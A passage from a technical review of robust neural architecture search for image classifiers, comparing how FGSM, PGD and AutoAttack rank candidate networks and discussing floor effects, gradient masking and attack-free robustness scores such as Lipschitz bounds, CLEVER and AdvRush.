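| PGD-20 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 50.75 | 44.69 |
| AutoAttack | not run | not run | 47.13 | 40.40 |
| One-step attack, L2 | 54.99 | 58.35 | 76.25 | 77.88 |
| PGD-20, L2 | 0.28 | 8.69 | 64.45 | 72.83 |
| AutoAttack, L2 | not run | not run | 60.79 | 70.98 |

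With standard training, the evolved network scores eight points higher than its ancestor under FGSM, so the search succeeded by its own measure. The advantage also carried over to new images and longer training. Under PGD-20, however, both networks score about zero, and Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be misleading to call the evolved network robust.

Adversarial training reverses the result, putting NSGA-Net almost seven points ahead of NERO-Net under AutoAttack. Counting all test images, NSGA-Net's accuracy is about 40%, compared with 34% for NERO-Net. The difference is much larger than the variation between training runs, which has a standard deviation of less than one point.

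After adversarial training, both FGSM and AutoAttack rank NSGA-Net first, FGSM by almost five points. The reversal therefore came from the training, not the choice of attack, and a search that scored these two architectures after adversarial training would have ranked NSGA-Net higher even with FGSM.

Valentim and colleagues suggest that the adversarial training didn't suit their network, NERO-Net. It has 26.72 million parameters, compared with 3.37 million for NSGA-Net, so it may need more data and more epochs to converge. They trained both networks with the same settings to keep the comparison fair, but those settings may work better for small networks. In preliminary experiments with standard training, changing only the training settings measurably changed one architecture's accuracy under attack.

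This explanation fits only part of the evidence. After adversarial training, NERO-Net's clean accuracy is within a point of NSGA-Net's, and its accuracy under L2 attacks is ten points higher. A network that had failed to converge would probably have done worse on both measures. The L2 advantage is a little less certain than the other AutoAttack results, because Valentim and colleagues ran only two of the four component attacks, both gradient-based, after finding that the other two added less than 0.1 points in the main test.

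The experiment can't separate several possible causes of the AutoAttack result:

- FGSM may have favoured an architecture whose advantage exists only after standard training.
- The search may have picked a good architecture that then needed different adversarial training.
- NERO-Net's size may matter, since the score put no penalty on parameters and the two networks differ eightfold.

A search guided only by clean accuracy, with the same starting point and limits, would have shown how much of the outcome was due to FGSM. Adversarially training several of the 500 best-of-generation candidates would have shown whether higher FGSM scores generally led to better or worse results under AutoAttack. The only available comparison is between one winner and one ancestor, and this pair may be unusual, because Wu and colleagues found that in NAS-Bench-201 the FGSM ranking after standard training agrees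 closely with the PGD ranking after adversarial training (ρ = 0.94).

### The floor effect

Valentim and colleagues knew that FGSM overestimates robustness, but they expected a stronger attack to reduce nearly all their candidates' accuracy to zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing among them. This is called a floor effect.

Their own test results support the argument. The best candidate correctly classified 87.49% of the 3,500 scoring images, or about 3,060. If 0.13% of those were still classified correctly under PGD-20, as in the final test, that would be four images, compared with none for NSGA-Net.

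The floor would have been especially damaging with NERO-Net's score, $F_4$. When $A_c$, the share of correct answers that survive the attack, is tiny, $F_4$ is close to $17A_c$, and clean accuracy barely affects it. At $A_c$ = 0.0013, raising clean accuracy from 80% to 90% would change the score by less than 0.0001, while one more surviving image would add about 0.005. The search would have selected candidates based on whether a handful of images survived the attack. A weighted sum would be less damaging, because when $A$ is near zero for every candidate, it ranks them by clean accuracy.

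Other results suggest that accuracy doesn't always fall to zero. The ten-step PGD used by Devaguptapu and colleagues left between 3% and 26% accuracy at the same budget, but the attack may have been too weak. Their NSGA-Net kept 11.1% accuracy after ten steps of 2/255, whereas the NSGA-Net that Valentim and colleagues trained kept none after twenty steps of the same size. The two networks were trained differently and may have had different architectures, so the number of steps may not fully explain the gap. Still, if ten more steps can remove 11 percentage points, a ranking by ten-step PGD has some of the same weakness as a ranking by FGSM.

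Wu and colleagues provide a broader test. Using the data from Jung and colleagues, they calculated rank correlations for all 6,466 clean-trained networks at a budget of 8/255:

| Pair of rankings | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and FGSM | 0.891 |
| FGSM and PGD | 0.487 |
| Clean accuracy and PGD | 0.322 |

FGSM ranks the networks much more like clean accuracy does than like PGD does. It does contain some extra information about PGD, though. The usual formula for a partial correlation removes the part that clean accuracy can account for:

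$$\frac{0.487 - 0.891 \times 0.322}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.891^2)(1 - 0.322^2)}} \approx 0.47 .$$

If PGD had reduced every network to a meaningless near-zero score, this number should have been close to zero. So PGD at 8/255 still distinguished between some of the candidates. But this was the weak version of PGD described above, and a stronger attack would probably have distinguished between them less well.

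The floor effect is a good reason not to score clean-trained candidates with a strong attack at 8/255, but it isn't evidence that FGSM measures their robustness at that budget. PGD-20 left NSGA-Net with 0.00% accuracy and NERO-Net with 0.13%, and their robust accuracies can't be higher than that. Nearly all of each FGSM score, 39.73% and 47.88%, is therefore overestimate, and so is the eight-point difference between them. An FGSM ranking at 8/255 can only be useful here if the size of the overestimate correlates with something else the designer wants, such as resistance to smaller perturbations or robustness after adversarial training.

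### Lowering the perturbation budget

A search can use a strong attack and still avoid near-zero scores if it gives the attack a smaller budget. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of all images that a network classifies correctly and that no change of size ε or less would cause it to misclassify. After standard training, changes smaller than 8/255 are enough to cause errors on almost all correctly classified images, so every candidate scores close to zero at that budget, but the candidates can still differ at 1/255.

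For example, suppose three candidates each classify the same five images correctly. The second column gives the smallest fooling changes, in units of 1/255.

| Candidate | Smallest fooling changes | Correct at ε = 1/255 | At 3/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1, 2.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 3.5, 4.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 8/255, the search can't tell the candidates apart. At 1/255, it can see that X is much harder to fool than Z.

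The benchmark from Jung and colleagues shows that real candidates differ in robustness. Under APGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the best network kept 54% accuracy, while the winners of the search guided by clean accuracy averaged 19%. APGD is a much stronger attack than FGSM, but at this budget the candidates' accuracies still differ enough to select among them.

The L2 results for NERO-Net support the same conclusion. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by δ produces a Euclidean change of $\sqrt{3072}\,\delta \approx 55.4\,\delta$. An L2 budget of 0.5 therefore allows a change of about 2.3/255 per value if the attack spreads it evenly. Under PGD-20 with this budget, the clean-trained NERO-Net kept 8.7% of its correct answers and NSGA-Net only 0.3%. This difference between the networks was not visible under the stronger attack at 8/255. It suggests that the FGSM-guided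 search found some real resistance to small changes, although PGD-20 gives only an upper bound on that resistance.

The drawback of a smaller budget is that it changes what the search measures. In the example, X is better than Y at 1/255 but worse at 3/255. X resists every tiny change but no larger one, whereas Y is very easy to fool on some images and quite hard to fool on others. If the finished network has to withstand changes of 3/255, a search at 1/255 would pick the wrong candidate. With an even smaller budget, almost no image would change class, and the ranking would be close to the ranking by clean accuracy.

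How often rankings reverse depends on the candidates. Jung and colleagues found that rankings under the same attack at different budgets tend to agree more than rankings under different attacks. This suggests that lowering a strong attack's budget may distort the ranking less than switching to a weak attack.

The choice of attack still matters at a lower budget. The search that achieved only 13% of the available gain under APGD used FGSM at a budget of just 1/255. In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) tried to predict the CIFAR-10 results at this budget from scores of untrained networks, and the five most useful scores were different for each attack.

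A search like NERO-Net could use a stronger attack at a smaller perturbation budget. By the earlier count of gradient passes, PGD-20 would have added about 3% to its compute at any perturbation budget, but nobody has shown that this change would have produced a better final network. If the designer plans to train the winner adversarially at 8/255, a search that attacks clean-trained candidates at 1/255 differs from the final test in both perturbation budget and training method.

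## Rankings among adversarially trained candidates

When a search trains its candidates adversarially, an attack at 8/255 no longer reduces all their accuracies to near zero, so the search can compare them at the perturbation budget the finished network has to withstand. The largest body of evidence on how attacks rank such candidates comes from NAS-RobBench-201, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built by adversarially training the whole NAS-Bench-201 search space.

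### The same search space after adversarial training

Wu and colleagues trained the networks with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120 (images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16×16 pixels). They attacked every network with FGSM and PGD-20 at 3/255 and 8/255. The PGD-20 steps add up to 2.5 times the budget, so the attack had more room to change direction than the one Jung and colleagues ran on the clean-trained networks.

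The table compares the two benchmarks on CIFAR-10, with every attack at 8/255.

| Pair of rankings | ρ after standard training | ρ after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 0.487 | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy and FGSM | 0.891 | 0.989 |
| Clean accuracy and PGD | 0.322 | 0.985 |

FGSM and PGD rank adversarially trained networks in almost the same order. Clean accuracy gives a close ranking too, but FGSM adds information that clean accuracy doesn't provide. After controlling for clean accuracy, the partial correlation between FGSM and PGD is about 0.93, compared with 0.47 after standard training.

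Wu and colleagues also ran several search methods on the stored results, 100 times each, looking up 150 networks per run. The table shows the average accuracy of the networks that local search selected. The "best network" is the one with the highest average accuracy under attack.

| Local search guided by | Clean (%) | PGD at 3/255 (%) | PGD at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.6 | 69.2 | 47.8 |
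| FGSM at 8/255 | 79.4 | 68.9 | 48.1 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 79.4 | 68.9 | 48.1 |
| Best network | 79.4 | 69.2 | 48.2 |

Scoring with PGD instead of FGSM did not improve the results. A search that ran no attack scored only 0.3 points lower at 8/255 and 0.3 points higher at 3/255.

The search strategy mattered more than the score. Random search guided by PGD reached 47.1%, a point less than local search. DARTS reached 21.3%, and AdvRush, a version of DARTS designed to find robust networks, reached 33.0%.

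### Why FGSM's overestimate does little harm here

FGSM still overstates robustness after adversarial training, as the results at 8/255 show.

| Network | FGSM (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by DARTS | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.2 |
| Found by AdvRush | 35.2 | 33.0 | 2.2 |
| Found by random search with FGSM | 52.1 | 47.1 | 5.0 |
| Best network | 53.7 | 48.2 | 5.5 |

FGSM overstates the robustness of the adversarially trained networks more when they are more robust, which widens the differences between their scores without changing their order. Among the clean-trained networks that Devaguptapu and colleagues compared, FGSM overstated the robustness of some of the most fragile networks by the most, which reversed the ranking.

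Adversarial training may also make a single gradient a better predictor of the loss farther from the original image. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, cite an earlier measurement of the alignment between the gradient and the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. On CIFAR-10, the alignment rose from 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning to 0.90 after it, where 1 is perfect. If the loss keeps rising roughly along the first gradient, one step finds many of the adversarial images that twenty steps would find.

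### Predicting the result of adversarial training from clean-trained copies

A search that trains only its winner adversarially needs a score that predicts how robust each architecture would be after adversarial training.

Both benchmarks cover the same 6,466 architectures, so Wu and colleagues tested this by correlating each measurement on the clean-trained networks with PGD accuracy at 8/255 on the adversarially trained ones.

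| Measured after standard training | ρ with PGD after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 0.937 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.382 |

The strongest attack gives the worst prediction, even though the final test uses the same kind of attack. The floor effect partly explains this. A network that has learned almost nothing and gives nearly the same answer for every image keeps about 10% accuracy under attack, which can rank it above a good network that PGD has reduced to 2%. Adversarial training then replaces the weights, so whatever let the clean-trained copy classify a few attacked images correctly may be gone.

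Clean accuracy measures how well an architecture can learn from images, and this ability carries over to adversarial training. FGSM accuracy predicts the final PGD accuracy well because it mostly follows clean accuracy, but it also adds information. With clean accuracy held fixed, its partial correlation with the final PGD accuracy is about 0.66. Once clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy are known, PGD accuracy on the clean-trained networks adds essentially nothing to the prediction.

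These correlations suggest scoring candidates by a weighted sum of the clean rank and the FGSM rank, with about twice as much weight on the clean rank. By the usual formula for multiple correlation, this sum would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the final PGD ranking. Clean accuracy measured after adversarial training does about as well but takes eight times the compute. The weights come from the same data as the correlation, and nobody has tested the sum in another search space.

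The PGD result applies only to a budget of 8/255 and to the rather weak PGD attack that Jung and colleagues ran.

### What a correlation of 0.998 can hide

A simple model shows how much disorder among the best candidates a high correlation can hide. Suppose a score sorts $n$ candidates into $k$ equal tiers, with every candidate in its correct tier, but orders the candidates within each tier at random. A tier of $m = n/k$ candidates adds about $m^3/6$ to the sum of squared rank differences, so the total is about $n^3/(6k^2)$ and

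$$\rho \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

Four tiers are enough for a correlation of 0.94. The table applies this to the rankings above.

| Score | ρ with PGD after adversarial training | Tiers that would give this ρ | Networks per tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM after standard training | 0.937 | 4 | about 1,600 |
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 | 8 | about 800 |
| FGSM after adversarial training | 0.998 | 22 | about 290 |

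So a correlation of 0.937 is compatible with a random order among the best 1,600 networks. It is therefore unsurprising that NERO-Net lost its lead after adversarial training, since it and its ancestor were both good architectures. The real rankings are probably better than random within a tier, but Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker networks and less well near the top.

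Weak networks inflate these correlations because they do badly at everything, as the benchmark's results on corrupted images show. Wu and colleagues tested every network on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity, without any attack. The ranking by accuracy on images with artificial snow has a correlation of 0.989 with the PGD ranking at 8/255, slightly higher than the correlation for clean accuracy. JPEG compression gives 0.984 and frost 0.985. Only reduced contrast gives a negative correlation, −0.574. Nearly any test that separates networks that learn well from those that hardly learn would rank this search space about as PGD does, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a score specifically measures resistance to attacks.

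FGSM and PGD were also run on the same trained weights, so a network whose training happened to go well would rank higher under both. The two rankings would therefore agree somewhat less if the attacks were run on separately trained copies of each architecture.

Misranking the top candidates in this benchmark does little harm. The ten best networks use nearly the same cell, with a 3×3 convolution on most edges and a skip connection on one, so picking the wrong one lowers accuracy by a few tenths of a point, less than the change from retraining NERO-Net or its ancestor. In a space with more varied good candidates, a search with the same correlation could lose more.

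A single disastrous candidate could go unnoticed in these figures too, as in the earlier example of five bad candidates in a thousand. This is unlikely for PGD, because the local searches guided by FGSM ended within 0.1 points of the best network. Those searches don't rule it out for stronger attacks. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on every network, but their correlation table covers only clean accuracy, FGSM and PGD, and the lookup tool on their project page shows only the two simpler attacks.

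The check for gradient masking covered five networks. Each was the most robust of the architectures whose cells delete a given number of their six edges, from none to four. The table shows three of the five.

| Deleted edges | Clean (%) | FGSM, 3/255 (%) | PGD, 3/255 (%) | Square, 3/255 (%) | PGD, 32/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46 | 69.75 | 69.24 | 69.29 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 78.42 | 68.32 | 67.79 | 67.86 | 0.80 |
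| 4 | 53.20 | 45.60 | 45.28 | 44.27 | 1.93 |

On the network with four deleted edges, Square lowers accuracy by one point more than PGD does, a mild sign of gradient masking. That network is more than 20 points behind the leaders, so the error couldn't change which candidate ranks first. With a large enough budget, PGD reduced the accuracy of all five networks to zero.

### FGSM against AutoAttack

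Feng and colleagues list nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with results under both FGSM and AutoAttack. Two are hand-designed, two come from searches that ignored robustness, and five come from searches for robust networks. The last network listed is the one they found with their own zero-cost proxy.

| Network | FGSM (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Rank under FGSM | Rank under AutoAttack |
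|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 54.64 | 45.86 | 43.22 | 8 | 9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.46 | 50.49 | 47.46 | 6 | 5 |
| DARTS | 58.74 | 50.45 | 46.79 | 5 | 6 |
| P-DARTS | 59.12 | 51.32 | 48.52 | 4 | 4 |
| RobNet-free | 59.22 | 52.09 | 48.56 | 3 | 3 |
| RACL | 59.29 | 52.18 | 48.59 | 2 | 2 |
| DSRNA | 54.49 | 49.11 | 44.87 | 9 | 7 |
| WsrNet | 56.12 | 47.17 | 43.91 | 7 | 8 |
| Found by the proxy | 60.20 | 52.75 | 49.97 | 1 | 1 |

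The squared differences between the FGSM and AutoAttack ranks add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/720 ≈ 0.93. The two attacks order three of the 36 pairs differently. FGSM ranks DSRNA below ResNet-18 and WsrNet, and DenseNet-121 below DARTS. AutoAttack reverses all three. PGD-20 gives the same order as AutoAttack.

FGSM overstates the robust accuracy of all nine networks by 9.6 to 12.2 points relative to AutoAttack. Because the overstatement varies by only 2.6 points, a search that picked the network with the highest FGSM accuracy from any subset of the nine would fall at most 2.6 points short of the best network in that subset under AutoAttack.

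Some of the agreement is luck. RACL, RobNet-free and P-DARTS score within 0.07 points of each other under AutoAttack, so retraining them could easily change their order.

Feng and colleagues also trained a slightly different set of networks on four other datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The strongest attack they report for those two is PGD-20. The correlations below are calculated from their results.

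| Dataset | Networks | Compared with FGSM | ρ | Place of the FGSM winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | AutoAttack | 0.93 | 1st |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | AutoAttack | 0.93 | 1st |
| ImageNet | 11 | AutoAttack | 0.94 | 1st |
| SVHN | 11 | PGD-20 | 0.75 | 1st |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 11 | PGD-20 | 0.80 | 7th |

The SVHN figure is doubtful because WsrNet has higher accuracy under PGD-20 (84.20%) than under FGSM (76.67%), although PGD-20 should be the stronger attack. One of these numbers is probably wrong, or the PGD run had bad settings.

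### Adversarially trained networks that FGSM badly overrates

On Tiny-ImageNet, the network that ranked first on the other four datasets keeps 32.81% accuracy under FGSM, over four points more than any other network. Under PGD-20 it keeps only 15.72%, and six of the other ten networks do better. Without this network, the correlation over the remaining ten would be about 0.98.

The rank of the network that Ou and colleagues found with ARNAS also depended on the dataset and the attack. Among the 11 networks they compared on CIFAR-10, it was the most robust under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, where they compared three networks, it did best under FGSM and worst under PGD-20.

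| Network on Tiny-ImageNet | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARNAS | 54.18 | 50.00 | 21.49 |
| WideResNet-34-12 | 52.10 | 27.82 | 24.83 |
| P-DARTS | 45.94 | 24.36 | 22.74 |

FGSM succeeds against ARNAS on only 4% of images, while PGD-20 succeeds on 33%, so the first gradient must be a poor guide for attacking this network. The pattern resembles catastrophic overfitting, although Ou and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD. They instead take the FGSM result as a sign that the architecture transfers well to harder tasks. Evidently, FGSM may not measure an architecture's robustness accurately on another dataset even if it did so on CIFAR-10.

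Their CIFAR-10 comparison contains an even larger error. The comparison includes ABanditNAS-10, which comes from a search that gradually drops operations unlikely to make a network robust.

| Attack | ABanditNAS-10 (%) | ARNAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.64 | 85.92 |
| FGSM | 81.31 | 62.45 |
| PGD-20 | 50.51 | 55.87 |
| 100-step PGD | 45.73 | 55.43 |
| APGD | 29.31 | 54.84 |
| AutoAttack | 16.03 | 52.66 |

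ABanditNAS-10 ranks first of the 11 networks under FGSM, by almost 19 points, and last under AutoAttack, by 27 points. Including it lowers the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.48. It also has the highest clean accuracy, so any score that combines clean accuracy with FGSM accuracy would rank it first. PGD-20 would have ranked it seventh, low enough not to be selected, but still overstates its robust accuracy by at least 34 points.

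The transfer tests by Ou and colleagues suggest that ABanditNAS-10 has masked gradients. Images made by attacking ARNAS reduce its accuracy to 67.80%, much lower than FGSM does, even though FGSM uses ABanditNAS-10's own gradients. AdvRush shows the usual pattern, with FGSM on the network itself reducing accuracy to 59.98% and the transferred images reducing it to 64.65%. Images made by attacking ABanditNAS-10 also barely fool other networks.

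Ou and colleagues report that all 11 networks had the same seven-step PGD training. If so, adversarial training with PGD doesn't reliably prevent gradient masking, and something in this architecture causes it. NAS-Bench-201, with its five simple operations, may not contain such a network, which would explain why FGSM appears to work so well there.

### Other training methods, larger networks and transformers

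All the results so far come from networks trained with attacks similar to those used to score them. FGSM and PGD, including the PGD used in training, both follow the gradient and limit the change to each pixel value. Agreement between them is weak evidence of robustness to changes measured in another way. For example, NERO-Net trailed its ancestor under the attacks it trained against but led by ten points under L2 attacks.

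Training that uses less compute can widen the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, even for a strong version of PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a one-step training method meant to avoid the collapse that Wong and colleagues described. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. That gap is almost nine points, compared with 2.3 to 4.0 points between 100-step PGD and AutoAttack for the nine CIFAR-10 networks above. If a search trained its candidates this way, a uniform nine-point gap wouldn't change their ranking, but a larger gap has more room to vary between candidates.

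Results from larger convolutional networks give some support for using PGD-20. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compares a WideResNet-28-10 with searched networks of up to 129 million parameters.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 55.90 | 51.66 |
| Searched | 18.8 | 60.48 | 57.66 |
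| Searched | 37.4 | 61.08 | 58.68 |
| Searched | 129 | 62.58 | 59.98 |

The ranking is the same under both attacks and on CIFAR-100. This is an easy test because the searched networks differ mainly in size and the hand-designed network is far behind.

Much less is known about transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that NAS-RobBench-201 contains no transformers, but Gambella and colleagues still present it in 2026 as the common framework for evaluating robust searches. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) offers a benchmark of searched transformers, but it tests them on data that differ in distribution from the training data, not on adversarial attacks. *Exploring the Relationship Between Architectural Design and Adversarially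 Robust Generalization* (2023) covers 20 adversarially trained architectures, including several transformers, but they are existing designs rather than candidates from one search space.

The closest evidence on transformers is for a different pair of attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares AutoAttack with black-box attacks, which don't use the target's weights, on published robust models that include Swin, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Models that resisted AutoAttack better generally resisted the black-box attacks better too. This did not hold among the best four, where AutoAttack succeeded on 25.48% to 27.14% of images. The model that did best against AutoAttack did worse than the other three against the black-box attacks.

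## Robustness scores that run no attack

ABanditNAS-10 ranked first among 11 adversarially trained networks under FGSM but last under AutoAttack. Some researchers have tried to avoid such errors by scoring networks on how strongly they react to small changes in an image, instead of counting successful attacks. Some of these scores need trained weights or supernet weights, while zero-cost proxies use a network's random initial weights.

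### The Jacobian norm

The Jacobian of a network at an image is a table of slopes. Its entry $J_{cd}$ is the rate at which the output for class $c$ changes with pixel value $d$, so for CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. For a small change δ to the image,

$$f_c(x+\delta) - f_c(x) \approx \sum_d J_{cd}\,\delta_d .$$

The score is the Frobenius norm of the table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm is low, small changes to the image barely affect the outputs, so the network should be hard to fool.

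But the norm doesn't account for how far the outputs have to move before the answer changes. The four-pixel classifier from the first section has weights (1, −2, 2, −1), so its norm is √10, or about 3.2. Multiplying the weights by 2,000 multiplies the norm by 2,000, although the classifier gives the same answers and is just as easy to fool. An FGSM test errs in the opposite direction, making the scaled classifier look perfectly robust.

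A network that gives the same output for every image has a norm of zero, the best possible score. A search therefore has to combine the norm with some measure of clean accuracy.

### Lipschitz bounds

Dividing the correct class's lead by the slope solves the scaling problem. Let $g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class $c$ over another class $j$. A Lipschitz constant $L_j$ is a limit on how fast this lead can change:

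$$|g_j(x+\delta) - g_j(x)| \le L_j \|\delta\| .$$

The lead can't reach zero until $L_j\|\delta\|$ is at least $g_j(x)$. So no change smaller than

$$\min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}$$

can alter the answer. If the budget limits each pixel value separately, the right $L_j$ is the largest sum of absolute slopes anywhere in the region. For the four-pixel classifier, the lead is 0.1 and the sum is 6, so every change below about 0.017 per pixel is harmless. After scaling, the lead is 200 and the sum 12,000, which gives the same answer.

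This bound holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. Finding $L_j$ is hard for a deep network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid limit on it, but often a very loose one.

Jung and colleagues describe RACL as a gradient-based search that constrains a supernet's architecture parameters to reduce the Lipschitz constant. A related search, DSRNA, maximises either a certified lower bound on robustness or a bound based on the Jacobian norm.

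Neither RACL nor DSRNA has a clear advantage in the earlier comparison of nine networks. Under AutoAttack, RACL's network did about as well as the one from P-DARTS, which does not optimize for robustness. DSRNA's network did worse than the one from plain DARTS, but it is also the smallest of the nine.

### Estimating the constant by sampling

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating the Lipschitz constant near each image instead of bounding it over all images. They called their score CLEVER, for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. It works as follows:

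1. Draw many random points within a fixed distance of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the lead $g_j$ at each point, and its norm.
3. Divide the points into batches and keep the largest norm in each batch.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, to these values. Its upper end is the estimate of $L_j$.
5. Divide the lead by the estimate, and take the smallest result over the other classes.

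The fourth step requires the fit because the largest slope in a random sample is nearly always smaller than the largest in the region. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still presents CLEVER as the example of estimating the constant with extreme value theory.

Weng and colleagues argued that robustness measured with an attack depends on the quality of the attack as well as the network. They reported that their CLEVER score, which runs no attack, agreed with the size of the input changes that strong attacks needed to fool several large ImageNet networks.

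Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a lower bound is not necessarily a lower bound. His counterexample adds a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network to round each pixel value to one of 255 levels. This hardly changes the network's input, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER scores the network as perfectly robust.

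The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If each ramp takes up a hundred-millionth of a step and CLEVER samples 1,000 points around an image with 3,072 pixel values, the chance that any value lands on a ramp is about 3%. CLEVER will therefore most likely estimate a Lipschitz constant of zero, even though the true constant is very large.

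Goodfellow also pointed out that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Rounding errors can produce the same effect in a network without a staircase, for example when an activation function becomes so flat that the computer stores its slope as zero.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, handling the staircase with the smooth gradient approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used against similar defences. This works if someone knows which layer causes the problem. In an architecture search, the designer knows every available operation in advance and could prepare a substitute for any that rounds its input. This would still miss masking that arises from a combination of ordinary layers.

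CLEVER avoids one form of masking because it uses the lead between classes instead of the training loss. The scaled four-pixel classifier therefore gets the correct score even though its loss gradient has vanished.

For a search, the larger obstacle is computation. With 1,000 sample points per image, CLEVER needs 50 times as many gradients as PGD-20.

### Curvature and AdvRush

Slopes describe the loss only very close to the image. The next term in the expansion involves the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values:

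$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the image. The largest eigenvalue of $H$, written $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply.

Suppose two networks have the same loss and the same gradient at an image. The gradient has length 1 and points in the direction of greatest curvature, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is 2 for the first network and 50 for the second. A change of Euclidean length 0.5 in that direction raises the loss by 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in the first network and by 0.5 + 6.25 = 6.75 in the second. At a length of 0.01, the increases are much closer, at 0.0101 and 0.0125.

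*AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) bases its search on this idea. It relies on a theorem by Zhao and colleagues that the highest loss an attack can reach tracks $\lambda_{\max}$ under three conditions: the clean loss is the same for all networks compared, the expansion above is accurate, and the gradient points almost exactly in the direction of greatest curvature.

The theorem compares networks that share one architecture and differ in their weights, whereas a search compares architectures, which also differ in clean loss. Even if all three conditions hold, the attacked loss depends on the gradient's length as well as the curvature. The theorem makes the score plausible but doesn't prove it ranks architectures correctly.

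The full Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries. AdvRush avoids computing it by checking how much the gradient changes over a short step:

$$L_\lambda = \big\| \nabla_x L(x + h z^*) - \nabla_x L(x) \big\|, \qquad z^* = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|} .$$

FGSM also uses the direction $z^*$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, AdvRush's step of $h = 1.5$ moves each value by $1.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.027$, or about 7/255. AdvRush therefore produces an FGSM image at close to the usual perturbation size, but it uses the image only to check whether the gradient has changed and doesn't check the network's prediction.

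The search is a version of DARTS. Mok and colleagues trained the supernet normally for 50 epochs, then added $0.01 \times L_\lambda$ to the loss for ten more. After seven-step adversarial training, the resulting network had 87.30% clean accuracy and 50.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.37% and 48.52% for P-DARTS.

Mok and colleagues also tried adding attacks to the supernet's training instead. The best network found with an FGSM loss had 48.76% accuracy under PGD-20, and the best found with a PGD loss had 46.81%, compared with 53.07% for AdvRush. They suspect that alternating between clean and attacked images disrupted the search. The networks found with attacks were also smaller, at 2.1 to 3.0 million parameters compared with 4.2 million, which may explain part of the difference.

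A smoothness term doesn't fix a search that fails for other reasons. In the NAS-Bench-201 space, AdvRush did better than plain DARTS but far worse than random search.

### Jacobian and Hessian scores on a whole search space

Jung and colleagues computed the Jacobian norm and the largest Hessian eigenvalue for all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, once with random weights and once with the weights from standard training. They averaged each score over ten batches of 256 images, then compared the resulting rankings with the networks' rankings under attack.

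The Jacobian ranking agreed well with the ranking under FGSM. It also agreed well with the rankings under PGD, APGD and Square at small budgets, but this agreement weakened as the budget grew, most of all for APGD. The Hessian score behaved in much the same way.

The expansion suggests the opposite for the Hessian, since curvature should matter more at larger distances. Two likely reasons for the discrepancy are the floor effect and the expansion becoming inaccurate at distances well below 8/255.

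The score may also agree with attack results at small budgets because it predicts clean accuracy. A tiny budget changes few answers, so the ranking under attack is almost the ranking by clean accuracy. The FGSM ranking stays close to clean accuracy even at 8/255. A score that only predicted clean accuracy would therefore show the same pattern, agreeing with FGSM at every budget and with stronger attacks only at small ones. Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy would show whether the Jacobian and Hessian help predict robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

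### CRoZe

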